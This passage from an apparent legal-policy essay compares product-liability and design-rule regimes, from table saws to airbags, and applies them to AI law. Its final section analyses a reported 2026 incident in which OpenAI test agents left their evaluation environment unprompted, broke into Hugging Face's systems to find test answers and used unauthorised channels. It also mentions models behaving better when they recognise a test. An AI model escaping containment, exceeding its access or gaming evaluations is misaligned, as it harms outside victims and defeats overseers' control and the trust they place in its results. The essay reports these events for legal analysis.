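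Ryobi argued on appeal that Osorio was really demanding a different product. Gass had testified that the brake would add less than $150 to the price, which could nearly double the price of a $179 saw. The brake would also make the saw heavier, and wet wood could set it off by mistake. Ryobi reasoned that if this saw was defective, so was every cheap portable saw. The appeals court upheld the verdict in 2011. Torruella (2011) explained for the court in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* that Massachusetts law leaves the jury to balance cost and weight against safety, and that the injured person doesn't have to prove the alternative passes a cost-benefit test.

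The brake probably would have passed a cost-benefit test. The CPSC later estimated that an average bench saw (the small, portable type) causes $3,503 in injury costs over its life, while the brake would cost $338 to $1,210 per saw, including replacement parts and the loss to buyers deterred by the higher price.

Other manufacturers still didn't fit the brake, perhaps because paying damages was cheaper. Americans buy about 517,000 bench saws a year. At the CPSC's low estimate of $193 per saw for manufacturing, adding the brake would cost roughly $100 million a year, as much as 67 verdicts the size of Osorio's. Bench saws cause about 30,000 of the injuries each year, so if manufacturers couldn't pass the cost on to buyers, paying damages would be cheaper unless at least one injury in 450 led to such a verdict. Juries also disagree. In a similar case in Illinois, the jury found for Ryobi, although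 an appeals court ordered a new trial in 2013.

Liability may even have discouraged manufacturers from adopting the brake. Osorio alleged that they held back because, once one adopted it, people injured by the others' saws could cite it as proof that a safer design was feasible. That was only a plaintiff's allegation, but any court that compares a product with its rivals creates some incentive of this kind. A mandate removes that incentive by requiring every manufacturer to adopt the safer design at the same time.

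### Twenty-two years without a rule

Gass and his partners asked the CPSC for a federal rule in April 2003. The commission opened a formal proceeding in 2011, proposed a rule in 2017 and a revised version in 2023.

The proposal was a performance standard. A tester would move an artificial finger towards the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the saw could cut it no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. Cuts up to about 4 millimetres below the surface of the skin usually heal without surgery, and the commission subtracted half a millimetre because its artificial finger had no outer skin. A finger moving at one metre per second travels 3.5 millimetres in 3.5 thousandths of a second, so the saw has roughly that long to react.

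Manufacturers could choose how to meet the limit, and at least three methods existed. SawStop stops the blade with a brake. Bosch's saw pulled the blade down with a small explosive charge. In the commission's tests, neither saw cut deeper than 2.8 millimetres. Felder's system detects a hand before it reaches the blade and uses electromagnets to pull the blade away.

The industry preferred its voluntary standard, which had required an improved removable blade guard since 2010. Hospital emergency departments treated about 30,100 blade injuries that year and 30,000 in 2021. The number of saws in use grew by 16%, so the injury rate may have fallen slightly, but the change could have been due to chance. Many people take the guard off to see the blade better or to make certain cuts. But a one-year study found that saws without the newer guard were seven times as likely to injure someone. The commission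 gave this study less weight than the long-term trend, partly because careful people may be more likely to buy saws with better guards.

The commission expected the rule to more than double the price of the cheapest saws and cut sales by 17% to 50%. It still estimated a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. These totals count all the injury costs as savings, even though the commission assumed that the technology would prevent only 90% of them. Correcting for this gives about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. Some people who couldn't afford a new saw would keep an old one or use a more dangerous tool, which would reduce the benefit further, by an amount that is harder to estimate.

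Most public comments on the 2017 proposal opposed it, and many woodworkers wanted to decide for themselves whether to pay for the brake. That position is reasonable for a hobbyist who works alone, but it is less persuasive in Osorio's case because his employer chose the saw.

In January 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing its saw because the saw infringed two of SawStop's patents. Bosch's system had an advantage over SawStop's because it didn't ruin the blade when it went off. The market lost a promising design, much as the third premise predicts, but the cause was patent law, not a safety rule.

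SawStop promised in 2024 to give up one important patent if the federal rule took effect, but it held many others. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, urged the government to drop the proposal, as reported in Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. The CPSC withdrew the proposal on September 29, 2025, so American table saws still have no federal rule of this kind. Under the Federal Register notice (2025), any future attempt must begin with a new proposal.

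The CPSC, under new leadership, later justified the withdrawal by saying that the rule would have mandated a single patented technology. The rule's text named no technology, but the claim was partly right about the market, because the only other company then selling such a saw in the United States was Felder, at more than $25,000. A manufacturer of $200 saws would have had to license SawStop's patents, invent something new within three years or leave the market. Congress, unlike the commission, can require a patent owner to grant licences. Requiring them at a fixed fee would have dealt with the monopoly and kept the safety benefit.

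### How AI differs from saws and bottle caps

A bench saw lasts about ten years and a large cabinet saw about 24, so a rule for new saws would take decades to reach every workshop. The developer of a hosted AI model can change every copy in a day. A new AI safety rule could therefore protect users much sooner, and a bad one would cost less to correct. But an update can also change what a regulator has tested, and even the three years' notice in the saw proposal would span several generations of models. Rules about lasting features, such as a record of what an agent did, should stay useful longer than rules about how to train a model.

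AI also makes it harder to replace a design rule with a performance standard. The CPSC knew which injury it wanted to prevent and could build something that resembled a finger to test for it. Nobody can list all the ways an AI agent might do harm, because its developer never specified most of its behaviour. A model can also sometimes recognise a test and behave better than it would in normal use. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do this in emissions tests, but a model may do it without anyone intending it. Performance standards are usually the better choice for ordinary products, but for some AI risks a simple limit outside the model, such as a cap on what an agent can spend, may be easier to check than any measure of how safely the model behaves.

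Regulators will also have less data about AI harms than they have about saw injuries. American hospitals report saw injuries in enough detail to estimate a national total, while the AI incident reports that California now requires cover only the most serious events at a few developers. This weakens the case for setting rules with confidence, but developers also have little accident data, so they may not know the right level of care either.

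Patients' lawsuits drove suppliers away from implant makers, and they could do the same to AI model developers. A developer that earns a few hundred dollars a month from a medical device company may refuse to sell to it if the developer could be liable for every patient the device injures. A contract with the company wouldn't stop those patients from suing the developer.

Safety features may also make AI users less careful. A hospital that buys a certified diagnostic system may check its results less often, just as some parents stopped putting medicines out of reach. But the risk may fall on different people. A table saw mainly injures the person using it, who can see the blade. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim didn't choose the agent and may not know it exists.

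## How design rules and lawsuits affect each other

If the CPSC's table saw rule had been in force when Ryobi built Carlos Osorio's saw, it would have changed his lawsuit. If the saw had lacked a brake or an equally good protection, his lawyers would have told the jury that it was illegal. If it had met the rule and still cut him badly, Ryobi would have told the jury that it complied. Ryobi might also have argued that the federal rule barred a Massachusetts jury from requiring a different saw.

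### Breaking a rule

Under a doctrine called negligence per se, which most American states apply in some form, breaking a safety law counts as carelessness in itself. The plaintiff must belong to the group the legislators wanted to protect, the accident must be of the kind they wanted to prevent, and the breach must have caused the injury. Suppose a state required heating software to keep homes above 8°C, and the maker of the heating agent left the limit out. The neighbour with the flooded flat would only have to show that the law required the limit and that the pipes froze without it, and would no longer have to argue about the cost of the limit and the chance of a flood.

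Breaking a safety rule supports a claim only if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case of 1874, a shipowner had ignored an order to keep animals in separate pens, and a storm swept a customer's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved the sheep, but the customer lost because the order was meant to stop the spread of disease. U.S. states differ in how much weight they give a breach. In California, a breach creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. Some other states treat a breach only as evidence of negligence.

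Negligence per se is little help to someone whose complaint is a missing log. If an agent wipes a customer's files and its maker kept no log, the missing log didn't cause the loss. The EU's Product Liability Directive is more helpful because it presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule. According to its recitals, this applies to a product that lacks a logging function required by law. Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires logging, therefore affects who wins in court as well as how engineers build the system. But it covers only high-risk systems, which would include the program that looks for tumours and probably not the heating agent.

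American AI laws often leave enforcement to the state. Examples are California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 law on frontier models. Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 to make clear that private citizens cannot sue under it, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026). They cannot sue a developer just for breaking such a law, but someone who already has an ordinary negligence claim might still be able to cite the breach as evidence. Courts have not settled this for AI.

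### Following a rule

Meeting a safety standard usually doesn't protect a manufacturer from liability. Courts treat most of these standards as minimums, because legislators can't foresee every product and the manufacturer may learn of a danger long before they do. Ford's 1972 Pinto met federal standards, which didn't require testing fuel tanks in rear-end collisions. A California jury still held Ford liable after a Pinto caught fire in a rear-end collision, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 1981.

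Compliance is still evidence of care, and it should count for more when the regulator considered the same danger that hurt the plaintiff. For example, a developer has a good argument that it took care if its agent breaks into a computer soon after passing a government test for break-ins. If the developer had only published a safety plan, that would show very little about the safeguard that failed.

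Some states go further. Texas presumes that a maker is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal standard for the risk in question, although the plaintiff can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate. From 1996 to 2024, Michigan gave makers of federally approved drugs an almost complete defence. The EU directive's defence is much narrower. It protects the maker only if obeying the law made the product defective, and a duty to be "appropriately" accurate is unlikely to do that.

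### When a federal rule blocks the suit

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and a jury's verdict in a tort case counts as state law for this purpose. Two Supreme Court cases about Standard No. 208, the crash-protection rule, show how hard it can be to tell when federal and state law conflict.

In 1992 Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, D.C. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and she sued Honda for not installing one. The federal safety standard then required only some of each maker's cars to have automatic protection, and makers could choose between airbags and other systems. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against her five to four because a verdict that every 1987 car needed an airbag would have defeated the Department of Transportation's plan. The department had deliberately sought a gradual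 introduction and a mix of systems, partly because it feared a public backlash against compulsory airbags and partly to let makers develop better alternatives.

In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the standard also gave makers a choice, here between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for an inner rear seat. Thanh Williamson was wearing a lap belt in that seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan when another vehicle hit it. She died, while relatives wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. This time the Court let the suit go ahead, without dissent. The department had allowed lap belts mainly because shoulder belts there didn't seem worth their cost, and it wasn't seeking a mix of the two. If a regulator's doubts about cost were enough to bar lawsuits, nearly every federal minimum standard would also become a maximum.

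Congress can also specify in a statute whether federal regulation blocks lawsuits. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) contrasts two cases about the Food and Drug Administration. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court held that the agency's approval of a medical device blocked tort claims against its maker. *Wyeth v. Levine*, still undecided when the paper was written, raised the same question for drugs, and in March 2009 the Court allowed the claim. The statute on devices expressly overrode state "requirements" that differed from federal ones, while the statute on drugs had no such clause for prescription medicines.

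### A claim with and without a log

A logging duty can help victims win claims that aren't about logging. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

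Suppose he sued the agent's developer to get his money back.

| Question | With a complete log | Without a log |
|---|---|---|
| What did he ask for? | His exact instruction | His memory against the developer's guess |
| How did the agent reach a deal? | Every message and tool call, in order | Whatever messages the other side kept |
| Could he have stopped it? | Any request for approval, and his answer | No reliable evidence |
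| Could the agent commit his money? | The permissions in force that night | Perhaps only the current settings |

If the log showed that the agent could accept payment terms without a spending cap or a confirmation step, Yao would let a court hold the developer or the company deploying the agent liable. If he had knowingly given it blanket authority to sign contracts, he would share the blame. Without a log, a court can't tell these situations apart. The plaintiff has to prove the case, so he would probably lose. (Even with a log, he would have to overcome the courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss.)

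Developers also know that logs help victims recover damages. Suppose an agent causes 100 accidents a year, each doing $30,000 of damage, and victims recover in full 60% of the time with logs and 20% of the time without them. The developer pays victims $1.8 million a year with logs and $600,000 without them. If logging costs $100,000 a year, the developer saves $1.3 million a year by not keeping logs.

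Yao proposes to remove this advantage by treating missing, selective or self-serving logs as evidence of a defective design. Courts could draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing record would have hurt the party responsible for it, and could also make that party disprove the claim. If victims then won 80% of cases without logs, keeping no records would cost the developer $2.4 million, while logging and paying the claims the logs support would cost $1.9 million. The developer would therefore keep logs even without inspections.

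Existing American law covers only part of this problem. Federal courts can punish a party for losing electronic evidence that it should have preserved for a lawsuit, but they may order an adverse inference only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. These penalties don't apply to a developer that never recorded anything, because it has lost no evidence. Yao's rule would cover that developer, but courts should apply it leniently where a log failed by accident. They also need to identify who controlled the logging, since a hobbyist who runs an open-source agent on a home computer may control it instead of the developer.

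Altered logs are harder to detect than missing ones. To make changes detectable, a developer can give each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry then makes all later codes wrong. A developer that holds the whole log could recalculate them, so it should regularly send the latest code to an outsider, who can check the log against it later.

The log also has to still exist when the victim sues. Under the AI Act, a hospital might have to keep the tumour program's logs for only six months, while the directive gives a patient three years to sue after discovering the damage and its cause. If a patient learns of the missed tumour after a year, the hospital could already have lawfully deleted the logs. Keeping every log for several years would solve this but would create a large store of medical data that hackers could steal. Legislators could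 instead require hospitals to keep most entries for a short period and those needed to reconstruct a decision for much longer.

### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a maker from liability if it meets certain conditions. The best economic argument for it depends on courts making mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer model companies whose products benefit society more than they benefit the companies themselves. If courts sometimes blame a company that did nothing wrong, the threat of damages can keep a useful product off the market.

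Invented figures for new drugs can illustrate their model. Each drug is worth $10 million to society before counting any harm, but its maker earns anywhere from nothing to $10 million, with every amount equally likely. Half the drugs are risky, with a 5% chance of a side effect that does $100 million of harm. A $2 million campaign to warn doctors would cut that chance to 1%. The other half are safer, with a 2% chance of the same harm, which a warning would not reduce.

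Courts wrongly classify 20% of the risky drugs as safe, and 30% of the safe ones as risky. To make the makers of risky drugs pay for the warning, courts must set damages of at least

*d = c / ((1 − e)p)*

where *c* is the cost of the warning, *p* is the chance of harm without it and *e* is the chance that the court mistakes a risky drug for a safe one. Here *d* is $2 million divided by 0.8 × 0.05, or $50 million. The maker of a safe drug then faces expected damages of 2% × 30% × $50 million, or $300,000. If it expects to earn less than that, it keeps the drug off the market, and society loses $8 million of net benefit.

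Suppose a regulator examines each drug before launch and grants immunity to those it considers safe. More safe drugs reach the market, but some risky ones that the regulator cleared by mistake are also sold without a warning. With these figures, the safe harbour does more good than harm as long as the regulator misclassifies fewer than two in seven safe drugs and fewer than two in seven risky ones.

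In the model, full immunity makes sense only if a product's benefit exceeds the harm expected if its maker takes no precautions. The drugs pass this test because their benefit is $10 million and the expected harm is $5 million. If a product fails the test, makers the regulator has cleared should still face negligence suits, but for lower damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think vaccines and other medical products may qualify for immunity but aircraft maintenance does not.

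Many AI systems probably benefit people who never pay the developer, and juries will make mistakes about them. But the model leaves out companies that can't pay for the harm they cause, and it relies on a regulator that examines each product and is usually right. When a developer earns a safe harbour by publishing its own plan, no such regulator examines the product.

### What immunity does to care

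The main objection to a safe harbour is that developers will take only the minimum care it requires, because further precautions, however cheap, gain them nothing in court. Shavell's example of combined regulation and liability shows how much this can matter. When firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, the best standard to combine with liability requires spending only $70 on care, because the threat of damages makes most firms spend more. If meeting that standard also brought immunity, every firm would stop at $70. The most dangerous firm would otherwise have spent about $89, so its chance of an accident would be more than six times higher. The average cost to society would rise from $94.73 to about $120 per firm.

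A legislature that grants immunity to developers who comply with its design rules needs a stricter standard than one that leaves lawsuits in place. It also has to keep that standard up to date, which is difficult when developers replace their models every few months. Weaker protection would do less harm. The law could reduce the damages that compliant developers owe, or presume that they took reasonable care unless victims prove otherwise.

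A law that limits lawsuits could also provide another way to compensate victims. In 1986 Congress protected vaccine makers from many lawsuits and set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. The fund does little to make vaccines safer.

### California removes the shield

California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, began as a broad safe harbour. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification at the time of an injury would have been a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

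According to the committee's analysis, immunity leaves injured people to bear losses they didn't cause and gives companies less reason to plan carefully. The analysis also found weak controls on the certifiers, which would have audited their own independence from the industry. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier. The attorney general could have removed a certifier after a certified model did significant harm, but that would not have helped the people already hurt, because the model was certified when they were injured.

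The original bill's idea of using specialist certifiers is a good one, because they could keep up with the technology better than a legislature. But if certifiers compete for developers' business, a developer has a reason to choose the most lenient one, and a legal shield makes a lenient certificate more valuable.

The version that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 has no liability shield. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which developers don't have to use. Auditors may charge market rates, but their pay can't depend on the result. An audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over AI harm, and failing to meet a standard doesn't create liability by itself. California's law is thus close to the ordinary rule that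 compliance is evidence of care.

The same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which will require auditors who check AI companies' compliance with state law to register from 2029. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

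### Illinois considers a shield for disasters

The Illinois bill SB 3444 would have given developers much more protection and required much less of them in return. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a frontier developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do at least $1 billion of property damage. It also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

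In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model, and follow the protocol until release. The protocol had to describe how the developer would watch for disasters after release, but the developer didn't have to do this to qualify for the shield. A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by accepting the EU's requirements for general-purpose models or agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. Some developers would therefore have received the shield for things they already did.

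The threshold creates a strange incentive because a developer can owe less if its agent kills more people. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an agent that, acting alone, kills 99 people. At $10 million a life, the developer could owe $990 million. If the agent kills one more person, the developer owes nothing. The Price-Anderson Act also limits liability for the largest accidents, but it requires reactor owners to provide about $16 billion for victims. SB 3444 had no similar requirement.

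OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, and its spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic called the shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and Weil told Munis that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. By May OpenAI had changed its position, or at least clarified it. *It’s just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a report that the company told the Illinois Senate it did not support the safe harbour. OpenAI said it had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national rules and that people had mistaken its silence on liability for approval.

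SB 3444 never left committee, and on May 22 the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The legislature instead passed SB 315, which both companies supported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. It is the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation. SB 315 leaves victims' existing legal claims in place but adds no new ones.

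### A design duty that users can enforce

California's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, takes the opposite approach. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025 as part of a group of laws that add "required features" to platforms and products, according to his office's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025). SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026.

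The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The reminder is a design mandate, which anyone can check with a test account and a clock. There is more room to argue about whether a suicide protocol is good enough.

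A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The plaintiff can rely on the statute instead of persuading a jury that a careful company would have included the feature. The $1,000 minimum gives people more reason to bring small claims than the €100 that German courts suggested for the Facebook leak. If an update removed the reminders for 50,000 minors and each could prove an injury, the operator would owe at least $50 million.

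An injury may be hard to prove, because a teenager may not have been harmed just by not getting a reminder. A family whose child died would still have to show that the violation contributed to the death. But the family wouldn't have to wait for the attorney general to act, and the new claim adds to its other rights. An operator that sends every reminder can still face a negligence suit like the Raines', although a jury may count its compliance in its favour.

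### What a federal law could displace

Congress could undo much of this state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order alone can't displace a state law. The September 2026 Senate draft and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would restrict state AI laws, but neither had become law by early December 2026.

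The wording of such a law would determine whether it blocked only statutes like SB 243 or ordinary negligence suits as well. In *Riegel*, the Court read a ban on state "requirements" to include the duties that juries enforce, and a judge might read the FRONTIER Act's ban on extra state "duties" the same way. Its sponsor, Lori Trahan, also drafted the strict-liability CLAIM Act, so she probably doesn't intend to block lawsuits. A clause preserving lawsuits would help but might not be enough, since the car safety statute had one and Geier still lost her suit against Honda.

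Regulators' reasons for a rule could matter as much as its text. Suppose Homeland Security wrote rules under the Kill Switch Act that let a company either slow a model down or stop it completely. If the department allowed the choice only to save companies money, *Williamson* suggests that a victim could still argue that the company should have been able to stop the model. If the department wanted some models to keep running so that hospitals wouldn't lose them in an emergency, a court following *Geier* might reject the same argument.

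## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach under each regime

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, but five days later OpenAI said they were its own.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing how well several models could hack, using versions with weaker safeguards than customers get. Without being told to, the models left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. An internal research model carried out most of the breach, but agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. That model belongs to a family OpenAI had begun releasing in June.

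The known harm is modest. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company found no tampering with its public models. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and informed the police. OpenAI (2026) added in a July update that its models had also used four accounts on other services. Neither company's account gives a cost for the damage.

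OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, in one case reaching several hundred rows of a live database. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

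### State safety plans and incident reports

California's SB 53 was already in force and required a safety plan addressing catastrophic risks from the internal use of models, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. But the developer decides what to commit to in the plan, so a plan with little about supervising hacking tests might still have satisfied the law.

OpenAI may not have had to report the breach to California. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the definition of a critical safety incident, which California shares with Illinois's SB 315 and New York's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act. Three of the four categories require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must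 show materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the increased risk is the hardest condition to meet.

They were writing in July, before OpenAI released its fuller account on August 26. That account strengthens the case for reporting, because in it OpenAI describes agents communicating through unauthorised channels and calls the breach a "warning shot". A developer that says this in public can't easily tell a regulator that the risk is no greater than before. Even so, a report that needs little more than a date and a summary shouldn't depend on three debatable conditions. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that no federal law fills the gap.

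### Whether the Kill Switch Act would apply

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The House text defines red-teaming as structured testing that is done in a controlled environment, simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. Once the agents were inside another company's servers, the environment was no longer controlled, so OpenAI could hardly call what followed red-teaming.

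OpenAI could still call its evaluation "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The word "other" implies tests that lack at least one feature of red-teaming, and that feature could be the controlled environment. OpenAI was running a fixed set of tasks and scoring the answers, which is structured in the ordinary sense. The government could answer that OpenAI was testing its models on practice targets, and that nothing the models did to Hugging Face was part of the test. This is probably the better reading, since the exclusion makes most sense as a way to spare companies from reporting every simulated misdeed. But a company facing penalties of $2 million a day would contest it. Congress could settle this by excluding only incidents whose effects stay inside the test environment.

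On a plain reading, the bill does not cover the research model, because OpenAI never offered it to anyone. But the bill defines covered technology only by the cost of the computing power used to develop it, and the shutdown duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity". If an older product makes OpenAI a covered entity, the duty might extend to every sufficiently expensive model it has trained, released or not.

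Even with full coverage, a duty to have an off switch would have changed little, because OpenAI could already stop its own tests. It began to do so on July 19, when its security monitoring flagged unusual activity, but by then Hugging Face had already detected the agents and removed them from its systems. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses on its models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. The company had been running an earlier version on other work but not on these tests. A duty to monitor would therefore have helped much more than a duty to have an off switch.

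A rule that hacking tests must have no internet connection might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had not given its agents direct internet access and so might already have complied. But Anthropic's test machines were online by mistake, which a compulsory check before each test would probably have caught.

After the breach, the Secretary of Homeland Security could have ordered OpenAI to preserve the model and its activity records. Those records would be valuable evidence for Hugging Face, but the bill exempts companies' submissions from freedom-of-information requests, so Hugging Face would have to sue to see them.

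### European duties before a model is released

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which had applied since August 2025, are more relevant to the breach than its rules on logs and stop buttons. Those rules were not in force, and they would not have covered the breach anyway because a hacking test is not a listed high-risk use.

But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes planned trials outside the laboratory, and this breach was unplanned. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test, and legal experts disagree. The Commission may have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, although the research model did most of the damage.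 OpenAI owed these duties for Sol if it had put the model on the European market by July 11.

Article 55 of the Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers to report a serious incident "without undue delay". Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen credentials don't fit easily into any of these categories, though exposed personal data might count as a breach of fundamental-rights law.

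JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials of their incidents. OpenAI has also filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over in the spring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, so a company that is unsure whether the duty applies loses little by reporting.

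The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, three weeks after the breach, with a unit of 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the Office sent developers its first formal requests on August 24. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, says the Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. It is uncertain whether the Office can fine OpenAI for conduct in July. It can fine a company that answers a request falsely, but Hugging Face would receive none of the money from either fine.

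The Product Liability Directive would not help either, since it excludes business data and unreleased products. It might not help even a private victim of a released model. Suppose the agents had used a model launched in 2027 to copy a hobbyist's private dataset. The directive covers the loss or corruption of data, and copying a dataset causes neither.

### What Hugging Face could claim in an American court

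Carelessness would be unusually easy to prove. By OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the breach. In early July the company opened a security incident over related activity, fixed some weaknesses and resumed the tests. The danger was therefore foreseeable. OpenAI was also already using one of the missing precautions elsewhere.

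The type of loss is a much bigger obstacle, because California courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial harm. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people from a Los Angeles neighbourhood. Suppose the breach cost Hugging Face $5 million, of which $200,000 was spent on rebuilding machines and the rest on investigators and staff time. Hugging Face could argue that the altered machines were damaged property and that the investigation was part of repairing them. If the court accepted only the first argument, Hugging Face would recover 4% of its loss.

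Even under strict liability, Hugging Face would have to persuade the court that its loss is one the law compensates. If courts treated hacking tests as abnormally dangerous, Hugging Face would no longer have to prove carelessness, but that is already the strongest part of its case.

Hacking law covers this kind of loss, and the federal statute lets some victims sue, but liability under both the federal and Californian statutes depends on what the defendant knew or intended. OpenAI told its models to attack practice targets and did not want them to attack Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a lawsuit that tries to overcome this problem. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI for "knowingly" accessing Hugging Face's computers or causing others to access them. The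 suit relies on AB 316, the California law that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI acted autonomously.

AB 316 removes a defence, but it does not establish that OpenAI knew anything. LASST's best evidence is probably the warning signs from May and June, which show that OpenAI staff knew agents had reached the internet, but not that staff knew the agents would enter Hugging Face. LASST must also show that it was itself injured, and it points to the dozens of hours its staff spent on briefings about the breach. It is asking for a court order but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

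California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*). The state argues that OpenAI misled people about its safety procedures and created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. California courts have used nuisance law to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes. A break-in at one company less obviously injures the public, so the state also relies on the wider danger. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that other developers share. If the state wins, the judge could order OpenAI to change its practices, perhaps by monitoring every hacking test, which would amount to a design rule imposed on one company after the accident.

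Senators Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act fits the breach best. Graham describes it as making both developers and operators liable for hacking, and OpenAI was both. Hugging Face would naturally sue OpenAI as a developer, because it would then need to show only that OpenAI had reason to know what its agents could do and lacked reasonable safeguards. The Act's criminal provisions could not apply to the July 2026 breach, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

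A right to sue also matters less if the victim doesn't want to use it or doesn't know enough to do so. LASST's founder said there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. OpenAI has helped with the repairs and given Hugging Face access to its cyber defence programme, which may be worth more to Hugging Face than damages. In Anthropic's case, two of the three victims would not have known that there was anything to sue over, or whom to sue, if Anthropic had not told them.

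| Law or bill | What it would have required before the breach | What it would give Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety plan that covers internal use | Nothing |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An off switch, if it covers the model at all | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Risk reduction and security, if it reaches the test | Nothing |
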